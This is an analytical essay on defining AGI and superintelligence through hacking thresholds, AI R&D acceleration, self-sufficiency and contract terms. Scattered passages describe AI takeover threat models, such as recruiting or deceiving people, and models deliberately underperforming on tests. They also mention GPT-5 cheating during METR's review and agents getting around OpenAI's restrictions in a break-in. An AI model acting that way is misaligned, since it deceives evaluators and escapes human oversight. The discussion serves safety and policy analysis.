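Real businesses have been harder to run than simulated ones. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the trials grew from one office machine into stores and cafés within a year, but the café in Stockholm has struggled to attract customers. A simulated machine on a busy street has customers from the first day, and software calculates how many of them buy something. The fifteen online shops had just over three days to find customers, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, success in the simulation has not yet led to profit in the real world, even though both tasks seem to require the same skill. This supports the critics, who doubt that ability in mathematics will lead to power, since those two are much less alike.

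### Danger without full generality

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized Bostrom's book for treating intelligence as a quantity "with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom uses a single dimension only to simplify, and that the danger does not depend on intelligence being one-dimensional.

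To show this, MIRI borrowed an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers that does not use the word "intelligence":

1. People can create systems that are better at programming than people are.
2. Those systems can create systems that are better still.
3. As programming ability rises, various specific reasoning abilities will tend to rise with it.
4. So, unless something gets in the way, those reasoning abilities will grow explosively.

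This argument does not require an AI to be good at everything. MIRI expected AI to specialize. It thought a self-improving AI would be more likely to learn electrical engineering than impressionist painting, because engineering helps with almost any goal. MIRI also doubted that any single number would be as informative about AI as *g* is about people, though the later benchmark studies suggest it was too cautious on this point.

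Davis also doubted that a better mind would bring decisive power. He noted that elephants have larger brains than mice but are not superintelligent compared with them, and that being faster does not make squirrels the rulers of turtles. He wrote of a computer's speed that "all that running faster does is to save you time". MIRI replied that saving time could be enough, since an AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. This large advantage would not require broad ability, although MIRI admitted that it would help less if the AI had to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. The persuasion experiments give the reply some support on a much smaller scale, since the AI beat experts largely by being faster.

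MIRI also defended the use of vague quantities. It imagined a Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that society's "knowledge level" will grow faster and faster. That quantity is far too crude for exact forecasts, because knowledge consists of many different things, but the prediction would have been correct and important.

Step 3 is the smaller claim that skill at programming will bring certain other skills with it, which still requires some generality. MIRI listed as an open question whether other abilities might lag far behind the ones that improve themselves. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Models have become much better at forecasting while also becoming better at programming, and they can out-argue experts in written debates, but they do not yet run real shops well. Nobody has shown that the programming caused the other improvements.

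The critics are therefore right that scores in mathematics and code do not establish an ability to gain power, but this is not enough to show that AI is safe. A takeover would draw on a limited set of abilities, and a weakness outside that set would not stop it. Some weaknesses within the set would not stop it either, because an AI could hire people or use other software for what it does badly. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI gets a person to mix the vials. It would be harder to make up for being bad at keeping to a plan for months, since an AI that lost track of its plan would also lose track of the people it had hired.

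## Defining the danger point by specific dangerous capabilities

A takeover would depend on only some of an AI's abilities, so one option is to assess those abilities separately instead of asking whether the AI is superintelligent. A dangerous capability is a specific ability, such as advanced hacking, that could enable catastrophic harm. A capability threshold is the level of that ability at which a developer or regulator must act. A list of thresholds then replaces the single label "superintelligence", and an AI can cross one threshold while remaining far below the others.

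### Watching a few abilities instead of waiting for AGI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should base policy on a few high-stakes capabilities and not treat AGI as a finish line. Hendrycks also led the work on the ten-part AGI Score, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the AI data company Scale AI.

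The paper still uses the word "superintelligence" for AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", but many of the dangers it describes require much less capable AI. An AI that was good at virology could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, even if it was bad at most other tasks. A government might gain a decisive edge from an AI that could track its rivals' nuclear submarines, which deter attacks because they are hard to find. The paper also warns of AI systems that improve AI so quickly that people lose control of the process.

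Results from November 2026 show how a finish line could mislead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed every task that Epoch AI took from its own staff's work, so an official waiting for AI to match office workers would have seen no reason to act. That same month, the model broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every attempt. A finish line can also cause alarm without helping anyone decide what to do. When OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived, a hospital could not tell from the announcement whether its computers were in more danger than the week before.

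The remedies in *Superintelligence Strategy* are less selective than this argument. The paper compares advanced AI chips to uranium and recommends that governments track their locations. But chips that could train a model to design viruses could also train one to translate leases, so restricting them limits every ability at once. A threshold for a particular ability becomes useful only when there is a model to test, or at least one whose abilities a company can predict well.

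### OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking

A threshold links a feared harm to something a company must do. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for hacking and a "Critical" level above it.

The feared harm is an attack on something many people depend on, such as a power grid. Attackers can get into such a system through a "zero-day", a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no days to fix. Finding zero-days in well-protected systems takes expertise that few people have. A model that could find them unaided would remove that limit.

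OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition of the Critical level as it stood in August. A model reaches this level if it can either find zero-days of all severity levels and turn them into working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one deliberately made difficult to attack.

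The two routes need different evidence. The first refers to real critical systems, without specifying how many count as "many". The second refers only to hardened targets, so a good simulation can provide evidence for it.

Testers cannot attack a working power grid, so they use substitutes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for AI. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". These failures don't rule out the Critical level, because a model can break into many systems without being able to break into the most difficult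 ones.

In August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it tightened security around the model, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions for signs of risky behavior, including during training. This is a cautious way to use a threshold, because the company has to act unless tests show that the model is below it.

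The policy does not require OpenAI to keep a model rated Critical off the market, so "Critical" does not mean "too dangerous to release." Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November. Someone who thinks such a model should stay in the laboratory disagrees with the policy's required response but may accept the reasoning that leads up to it.

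### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since tested both Astra models on a harder problem. Its earlier test was a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that test, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the new test, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. According to Constantin, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models worked without human help.

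| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." OpenAI's threshold doesn't mention cost, but the low cost matters as much as the success rate because somebody with $10,000 could pay for nearly sixty attempts at the median price.

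AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public would not get the same results. That was the right choice for measuring ability, because a company has to know what its model could do if somebody stole it or found a way around the safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Alert defenders might well interrupt an attack that lasts fifteen hours, so the result is better evidence about the network's technical protections than about a company that also has a security team.

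Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were only 78%, it would succeed all twelve times about one time in twenty. But the runs all attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level. The test fits the second route in OpenAI's wording well, because the target was hardened and the models had to find their own way in. The test can't show that the models meet the first route, which requires success against many real critical systems.

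### Three kinds of threshold

OpenAI's hacking threshold describes what a model can do by itself, while Google DeepMind's describes the expected consequences. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it would help attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. An evaluator therefore has to estimate who would use the model, what they would attack and how well their targets would defend themselves. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if defenders fixed the flaws before anyone exploited them. The reverse is also possible, since a model that can't finish an attack alone could still greatly help thousands of mediocre hackers.

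One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. The worry is that faster research, though harmless by itself, would bring other dangerous abilities sooner and leave people less time to prepare for them. It could also bring defenses sooner.

METR, the evaluator that investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, has tried to measure this acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3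 or 3 times.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

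METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. People who agree that progress has doubled could therefore still disagree about whether AI doubled it.

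The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic had measured its progress against a doubling. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. There, it gave a central estimate of just under two and called exceeding two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

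In November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

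Counting expected progress lets the company prepare for the change before it happens. It also makes arguments over 1.97 versus 2 less important. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check whether a model got into a network. A company that wanted to delay its obligations could forecast slower progress, and nobody could prove it wrong until later.

### Testing before the harm

The main advantage of a list of dangerous capabilities is that people can test a model for them before it hurts anyone. The only direct test of whether an AI could overpower humanity is a takeover attempt. By contrast, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, before its release, and nobody lost any data. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the same network, which is some evidence that it was less dangerous in this respect. People who disagree about whether either model is AGI can still agree on both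 results.

A list also avoids the dispute over whether AI ability is general. If a model can break into hardened networks, it doesn't matter to their owners whether its skill at hacking has the same source as its skill at mathematics.

### Dangers that a list can miss

People write thresholds for the harms they can imagine, but *Superintelligence Strategy* calls some future weapons "unknown unknowns", which nobody can yet describe. In the Zero Energy test, two models found a way into a network that security specialists had designed and others had reviewed, though none of them had deliberately left one. If experts can overlook a route into a network they built, they will probably also overlook some routes to a global catastrophe. People can add dangers to a list only as they learn about them, so the list will always be behind.

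Separate tests can also miss the effect of combining abilities. Suppose a company sets each of its thresholds at a 50% chance of success, and a model can try to get into a building's computer system by hacking it, deceiving an employee or paying an insider. Each method has a 30% chance of working, so the model is below every threshold. If the three chances are independent, the chance that all three methods fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the model has about a 66% chance of getting in.

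Combining abilities doesn't always increase the danger. If the model had to succeed at all three tasks, its chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%. So evaluators can't just add up the scores. They need to know whether one ability can stand in for another, which means testing whole plans as well as individual skills. They also need to test groups of agents, since those in the July break-in achieved more by leaving each other messages than they probably could have alone.

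Tests can also underestimate a single ability if the tester stops them too early. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so if AISI had ended every run after one day, the model would have failed at least half of them. AISI might then have concluded that the model was unreliable, when it only needed more time.

A model might also do badly on purpose, for example because it recognizes a test and expects a good score to bring tighter restrictions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check of GPT-5 for this. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, though the review did catch it cheating many times. OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. The method depends on the model writing down its real reasons and on the company answering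 accurately, and METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved. Success on a dangerous-capability test is therefore usually more convincing than failure, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake a break-in.

Abilities are becoming harder to measure even without deception. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make this point about the abilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR also notes in its assessment of Anthropic that the company's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Measurement is hardest for the strongest models, which are the most likely to be near a threshold.

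### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own thresholds, run many of the tests and announce the results. They know their models better than anyone else, but they also have a lot of money at stake. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. The company would find it hard to meet those commitments if a threshold stopped it from selling its best models.

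Both companies have nevertheless announced results that were against their immediate interests. OpenAI paused work after rating its own model, and Anthropic said it had met its research threshold when it could have kept arguing that it had not. This is evidence of some good faith, but neither company had to stop selling models as a result. A threshold that required a company to give up a lot of revenue would be a harder test.

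Outside review has found problems even when the reviewers accepted the company's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered weak partly because of its sample size. The company's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

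Reviewers also depend on the companies they review. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and according to the report, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if acceleration is dangerous, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

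AISI's test is more independent, since a government body designed the network and ran the attacks. But AISI still needed OpenAI to provide an unreleased model with the safeguards off. If a company refused such access, the public might have only the company's own claims about which thresholds its models had crossed.

### A threshold that mentions catastrophe

If a company sets its threshold at "able to cause a catastrophe", nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it without first deciding whether the model could cause a catastrophe. At least two of the four complaints about defining superintelligence by power apply here too, because any model over the threshold is dangerous by definition and the only direct confirmation, an actual catastrophe, comes too late. Google DeepMind's reference to severe harm is open to the same objections, though to a lesser degree, because it requires an estimate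 of harm rather than proof.

A rule that mentions harm can still be useful. A city can sensibly ban balconies that might collapse, but its inspectors need something to measure, such as whether a balcony can hold a certain weight per square meter. The risk of collapse is the reason for choosing that weight, and engineers can argue about whether it is high enough. A threshold for AI can work the same way if the rule specifies an ability and a test, and mentions the feared catastrophe only to explain why the rule exists.

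OpenAI mostly does this, because it describes what a model can do to hardened systems without saying that a catastrophe would follow. A skeptic can therefore accept that GPT-6.2 Astra is at the Critical level and still doubt that it could cause a catastrophe, perhaps because defenders would use similar models to find and fix the flaws first. Evidence about real attacks and defenses could help settle this factual disagreement.

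A definition that leaves out harm doesn't account for how the same ability can become more or less dangerous as the world changes. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is a serious threat if hospitals take a year to install fixes, and a much smaller one if they take a day. OpenAI's word "hardened" allows for some of this, because the standard for what counts as hardened rises as defenders improve. But this also means that a model at the Critical level today could fall below it in a few years without changing.

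Even when the definition avoids circularity, the name "Critical" can reintroduce it. Someone who argues that a model could cause a catastrophe because OpenAI rated it Critical is using the label as evidence. They would need to show what the model could do to real hospitals or power companies with people defending them, which the Zero Energy test did not measure.

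## Defining the milestone by self-sufficiency or economic effect

A threshold for hacking covers only one danger. People who want a single milestone but doubt that anyone can define intelligence sometimes choose a state of the world instead, such as a chip industry that runs without people or a company that makes a certain profit from AI.

In 2026, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who used to sit on OpenAI's board, argued for concrete milestones. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AGI was far off and each AI system did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam, the term was clear enough to tell listeners roughly what a speaker had in mind. If AI had improved evenly, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But its abilities are uneven, so it has met some people's definitions while falling well short of others'.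 In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was at least a decade away.

Toner thinks people mostly use the term either to predict that everything will change at some point or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For a prediction of change, Toner suggests naming the event that would cause it:

- AI research that no longer needs people, which could set off an intelligence explosion.
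- AI as adaptable as people, which could permanently destroy a huge number of jobs.
- Self-sufficient AI, which would not need people for energy, chips or anything else and could therefore dispense with them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

These are not equally concrete. Nobody has an agreed test for consciousness, and "as adaptable as people" could start the same arguments as "AGI".

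Toner recommends the word "superintelligence" for saying that AI has a long way to go. The word is also fuzzy, but it still describes something far enough beyond current AI to work as a landmark. One reader doubted this because they had already seen misleading definitions of superintelligence. The reader has a point, since people now use the word more loosely than they once did.

### AI that could carry on without people

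Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, had described the self-sufficiency milestone in January 2026 in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Some people were saying that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, noting that it could not run a vending machine profitably, but thought the term was too vague to be worth fighting over. Cotra proposed watching instead for a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems that, together with the machinery that supports them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

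First, the AI would have to avoid shutting down. Chips, power lines and buildings wear out, so it would need robots that could repair and eventually replace them and each other. Then it would have to make more copies of itself. It could start by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those gains would run out. To grow further, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers and power stations. Over longer periods, it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from its own factories, and protect its equipment from solar storms. Cotra expects all this to require science well beyond what people know today.

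Self-sufficiency is a much stricter standard than a high AGI Score because every essential job has to get done. An AI that excelled at 99 of the 100 jobs in making a chip would not be self-sufficient if neither it nor its robots could do the last one.

ChainCatcher quotes a similar definition of AGI from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He would count an AI as AGI if, once loaded into a robot body, it could continue civilization by itself after all humans disappeared. Buterin admits that this is very hard to measure, but thinks it captures the difference people sense between a tool that constantly needs them and something that can live on its own.

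Buterin's thought experiment gives the AI a body, whereas Cotra counts only the robots and factories that exist. Suppose an AI could run every power station in the world if it had a body, but people still ran them. It might meet Buterin's definition but probably not Cotra's, unless it could get robots into the stations before the power failed.

Buterin defines superintelligence separately from self-sufficiency, as the point at which people no longer add anything to productivity. An AI could be self-sufficient long before that, because people could still make it more productive after it stopped needing them. In chess, for example, a strong player working with a program could once beat the same program playing alone, but today the player adds little or nothing. The definition concerns whether people are still useful, so an AI could meet it while doing exactly what people tell it to do.

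Cotra considers it an advantage that the milestone depends on how widely people have put AI to work. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate as soon as AI can handle every part of its own production, and expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay this by no more than a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, would presumably disagree. Cotra's reasons apply best to AI companies, which are lightly regulated and fond of new technology. They apply less well to quartz mines and electricity companies, although Cotra suggests that AI companies could take over slow parts of the supply chain.

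Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast absurd, which suggests that defining the milestone by self-sufficiency makes it easier to see a disagreement about the future that was hard to see when people talked about "AGI".

### What people could no longer refuse

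Patel argued that power comes mainly from getting large numbers of people to cooperate. AI systems today depend on that cooperation to exist, because people generate their electricity, make their chips and replace their broken parts. If an AI seized control of a country, the country's engineers could in principle go on strike. A strike would not work against an AI with its own mines, factories and robots, so people would have to stop it by force.

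Self-sufficiency also matters for the most extreme kind of takeover because, as Cotra points out, AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would also destroy itself. This gives an AI a reason to wait only if it wants to survive and judges its own abilities correctly. An AI that failed either condition could still do enormous harm.

Defining the milestone by self-sufficiency is less circular than defining it as being "able to overpower humanity" because it doesn't mention a conflict. The claim that companies are building self-sufficient AI doesn't by itself imply that they are building something dangerous. Anyone who draws that conclusion also has to show what such an AI would want and whether people could still stop it.

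People could also gather much of the evidence safely. A chipmaker could send the staff of one factory home for a month and see whether the machines kept working. The full claim would be much harder to check, because chipmaking depends on suppliers all over the world and no trial lasts "indefinitely". Cotra expects a period in which robots and AI do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few people still working are replaceable. Engineers could still list the remaining jobs and watch the list get shorter, whereas no similar list exists for "able to overpower humanity".

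However, the milestone could come too late to be a useful warning. Cotra considers it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical work. Conquerors have usually needed the people they conquered to grow food. An AI could likewise pay, deceive or threaten people into keeping the power stations running and building the robots that would replace them. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. Cotra also finds the milestone useful for thinking about much weaker models. One that tried to take over would probably try to become less dependent on people, and its developers could watch for that.

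AIs could also reach this milestone without being superintelligent. Robots on a remote island might mine minerals, make chips slowly and run a few thousand copies of an AI that does whatever its owners ask. If this could continue without people, the AI population would be self-sufficient, but a modest navy could destroy it. Bacteria also reproduce without our help, and nobody thinks they are superintelligent. Cotra's definition sets no minimum for how fast the AI population must grow or how well it could defend itself. A peaceful population could later become dangerous by growing until it needed the land and energy that people use, but that is a separate prediction about its behavior.

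### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Toner points out that OpenAI has elsewhere defined it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which is a different standard. A system might be smarter than people but not outperform them at their jobs because nobody could trust it to work alone.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks which people the AI has to outperform, and whether anyone could measure this if laws or ethical objections kept the AI out of a workplace. The column also notes that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

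Even with perfect records, "most" is ambiguous. Suppose a town's workforce is 70 care workers who earn $30,000 a year and 30 programmers who earn $100,000. An AI that outperforms only the programmers outperforms 30% of the workers, but those workers earn 59% of the total pay. The AI therefore meets the definition only if we measure work by pay rather than by number of workers.

Measuring work in dollars creates another problem, because AI changes prices. If the AI makes programming 90% cheaper and the town buys the same amount as before, spending on programming falls from $3 million a year to $300,000, while care work is still worth $2.1 million. The AI now outperforms people at only about 13% of the work by value, so it no longer counts as AGI, even though it is as good at programming as before.

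The definition also depends on what a society pays for. Paid childcare counts as economically valuable work, but parents looking after their own children usually doesn't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making economic value the main goal of AI research because doing so reduces social and scientific questions to an economic measure.

Outperforming people at "most" paid work is the wrong threshold for a warning about power. An AI could meet it and still be unable to repair an electrical transformer, which would leave it completely dependent on people.

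Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed, according to Reuters. He now talks more about superintelligence, which he has described partly as AI that could do a job like president of the United States better than a person. An AI could make better decisions than a president without having any authority to carry them out, so this description sounds closer to power but doesn't require it.

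### The $100 billion test

OpenAI's definition became a contract term in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". The contract used almost the same words as the charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, after which Microsoft risked losing access to later technology.

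A lot of money depended on this vague phrase. Reuters reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and that these payments would essentially end with AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

A later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a report by the technology news site The Information about the 2023 agreement, which neither company had published. According to the report, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

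The profit required for AGI came from a limit on investors' returns, not from research on intelligence. Microsoft was aiming for a similar amount in early 2023, when its planning documents set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the investors had negotiated a limit half as high, AGI would have required half the profit, with no change to any AI. A corporate restructuring in 2025 removed the limit on Microsoft's returns, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), so the number lost its original basis.

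Profit also depends on competition, the price of chips and how well a company is run. If three companies have equally good AI and keep undercutting one another on price, most of the benefit goes to their customers and none of them may make much profit. A company with a weaker AI and no competitors could make far more. Apple has made roughly $100 billion in a single year, mostly by selling phones, so profit on that scale doesn't require general intelligence. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. The profit test also left room for argument, because it depended on whether the systems were able to generate the money, not on whether they had earned it.

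In October 2025, OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so less depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would still stop once the panel verified AGI. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

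Two months later they dropped the condition. OpenAI announced on April 27 that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total limit. GeekWire cites a report that puts the limit at $38 billion. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI went much the same way. Amazon invested $15 billion in February 2026 and promised another $35 billion if OpenAI either went public or achieved a major AI breakthrough. Reuters, citing The Information, describes that breakthrough as AGI. Amazon had paid in full by August, although neither condition had been met, according to 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*.

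Reuters compares the AGI clause to early catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague wording in some of these bonds led to long lawsuits, so the industry moved toward conditions that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. OpenAI and Microsoft could not find an equally checkable condition for AGI, so they settled on a date and a sum of money.

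### Growth and energy

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has dismissed announcements of AGI as a way of gaming benchmarks and proposed watching for 10% growth in the world economy instead, Reuters reports. At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years. No AI company could pass this test by training a model on the right questions. But growth also depends on wars, interest rates and harvests, and the effects of AI would show up in it only after they had spread.

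Toner is skeptical of economic measures, saying that some of the people who have thought most about them believe AI could transform the world without producing startling economic figures. Toner finds energy use more helpful, and gives the example of civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. In Cotra's scenario, if everyone died and the AI population kept building factories, nobody would be left to buy anything. Economic output as we now measure it would be zero, as would OpenAI's profit, but energy use could still be rising.

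## How bills, laws and public appeals define superintelligence

Economic growth and energy use would show that AI had transformed the world only afterward. A law meant to prevent harm needs a definition that officials can apply beforehand and that a company's lawyers cannot easily argue away. Two bills in the US Congress define superintelligence, but the main laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union do not use the word.

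To compare these texts, imagine a company with $50 million in annual revenue that trains an AI model to break into computer networks. The model is better at this than any human team and can work for days without help. It is worse than an average adult at most other mental tasks, from bookkeeping to planning a trip, and it cannot improve itself. Training it took 4.5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations.

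### Hawley and Blumenthal's three conditions

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, an AI is an "artificial superintelligence" only if it meets all three of these conditions or "can easily be modified" to meet them:

- It can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" while pursuing broad objectives.
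- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially change or improve itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

Only the last condition mentions escaping human control, and only through self-modification. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got around OpenAI's restrictions by finding flaws in its computer systems, without rewriting themselves. Circumventing oversight is also a much smaller feat than overpowering humanity, since secretly switching off one company's monitoring would count.

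The same condition is worded so loosely, with "potentially" and "could plausibly", that it covers almost any AI that can write AI software. It is also unclear whether an official would have to prove the "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity" or whether the phrase only describes what such an AI would be like, in which case the bill makes superintelligence dangerous by definition.

The condition about human performance is therefore the hardest to meet, yet it is weaker than Bostrom's standard. Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, whereas an AI that only matched people in most domains, which many people would call AGI, would meet the senators' condition.

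This vagueness would do little harm, because none of the bill's duties depend on the definition. They apply to anyone developing an "advanced" system, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those developers would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. The fine for refusing is at least $1 million a day. The department would also help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent, and would propose responses, possibly including nationalization.

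The bill describes escaping control much more broadly in its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", one of the incidents the program would test for. The definition includes any case in which an AI behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. The break-in at Hugging Face would easily qualify. Read literally, the definition would also include a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200.

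The hacking model is not a superintelligence under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because it is worse than people at most tasks. Its training also took too few operations to reach the bill's computing threshold, so its developer would have no duties. If training had taken three times as many operations, the company would have to join the testing program, even if the model were still worse than people at most tasks.

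### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more drastic bill on September 3, 2026. Their announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

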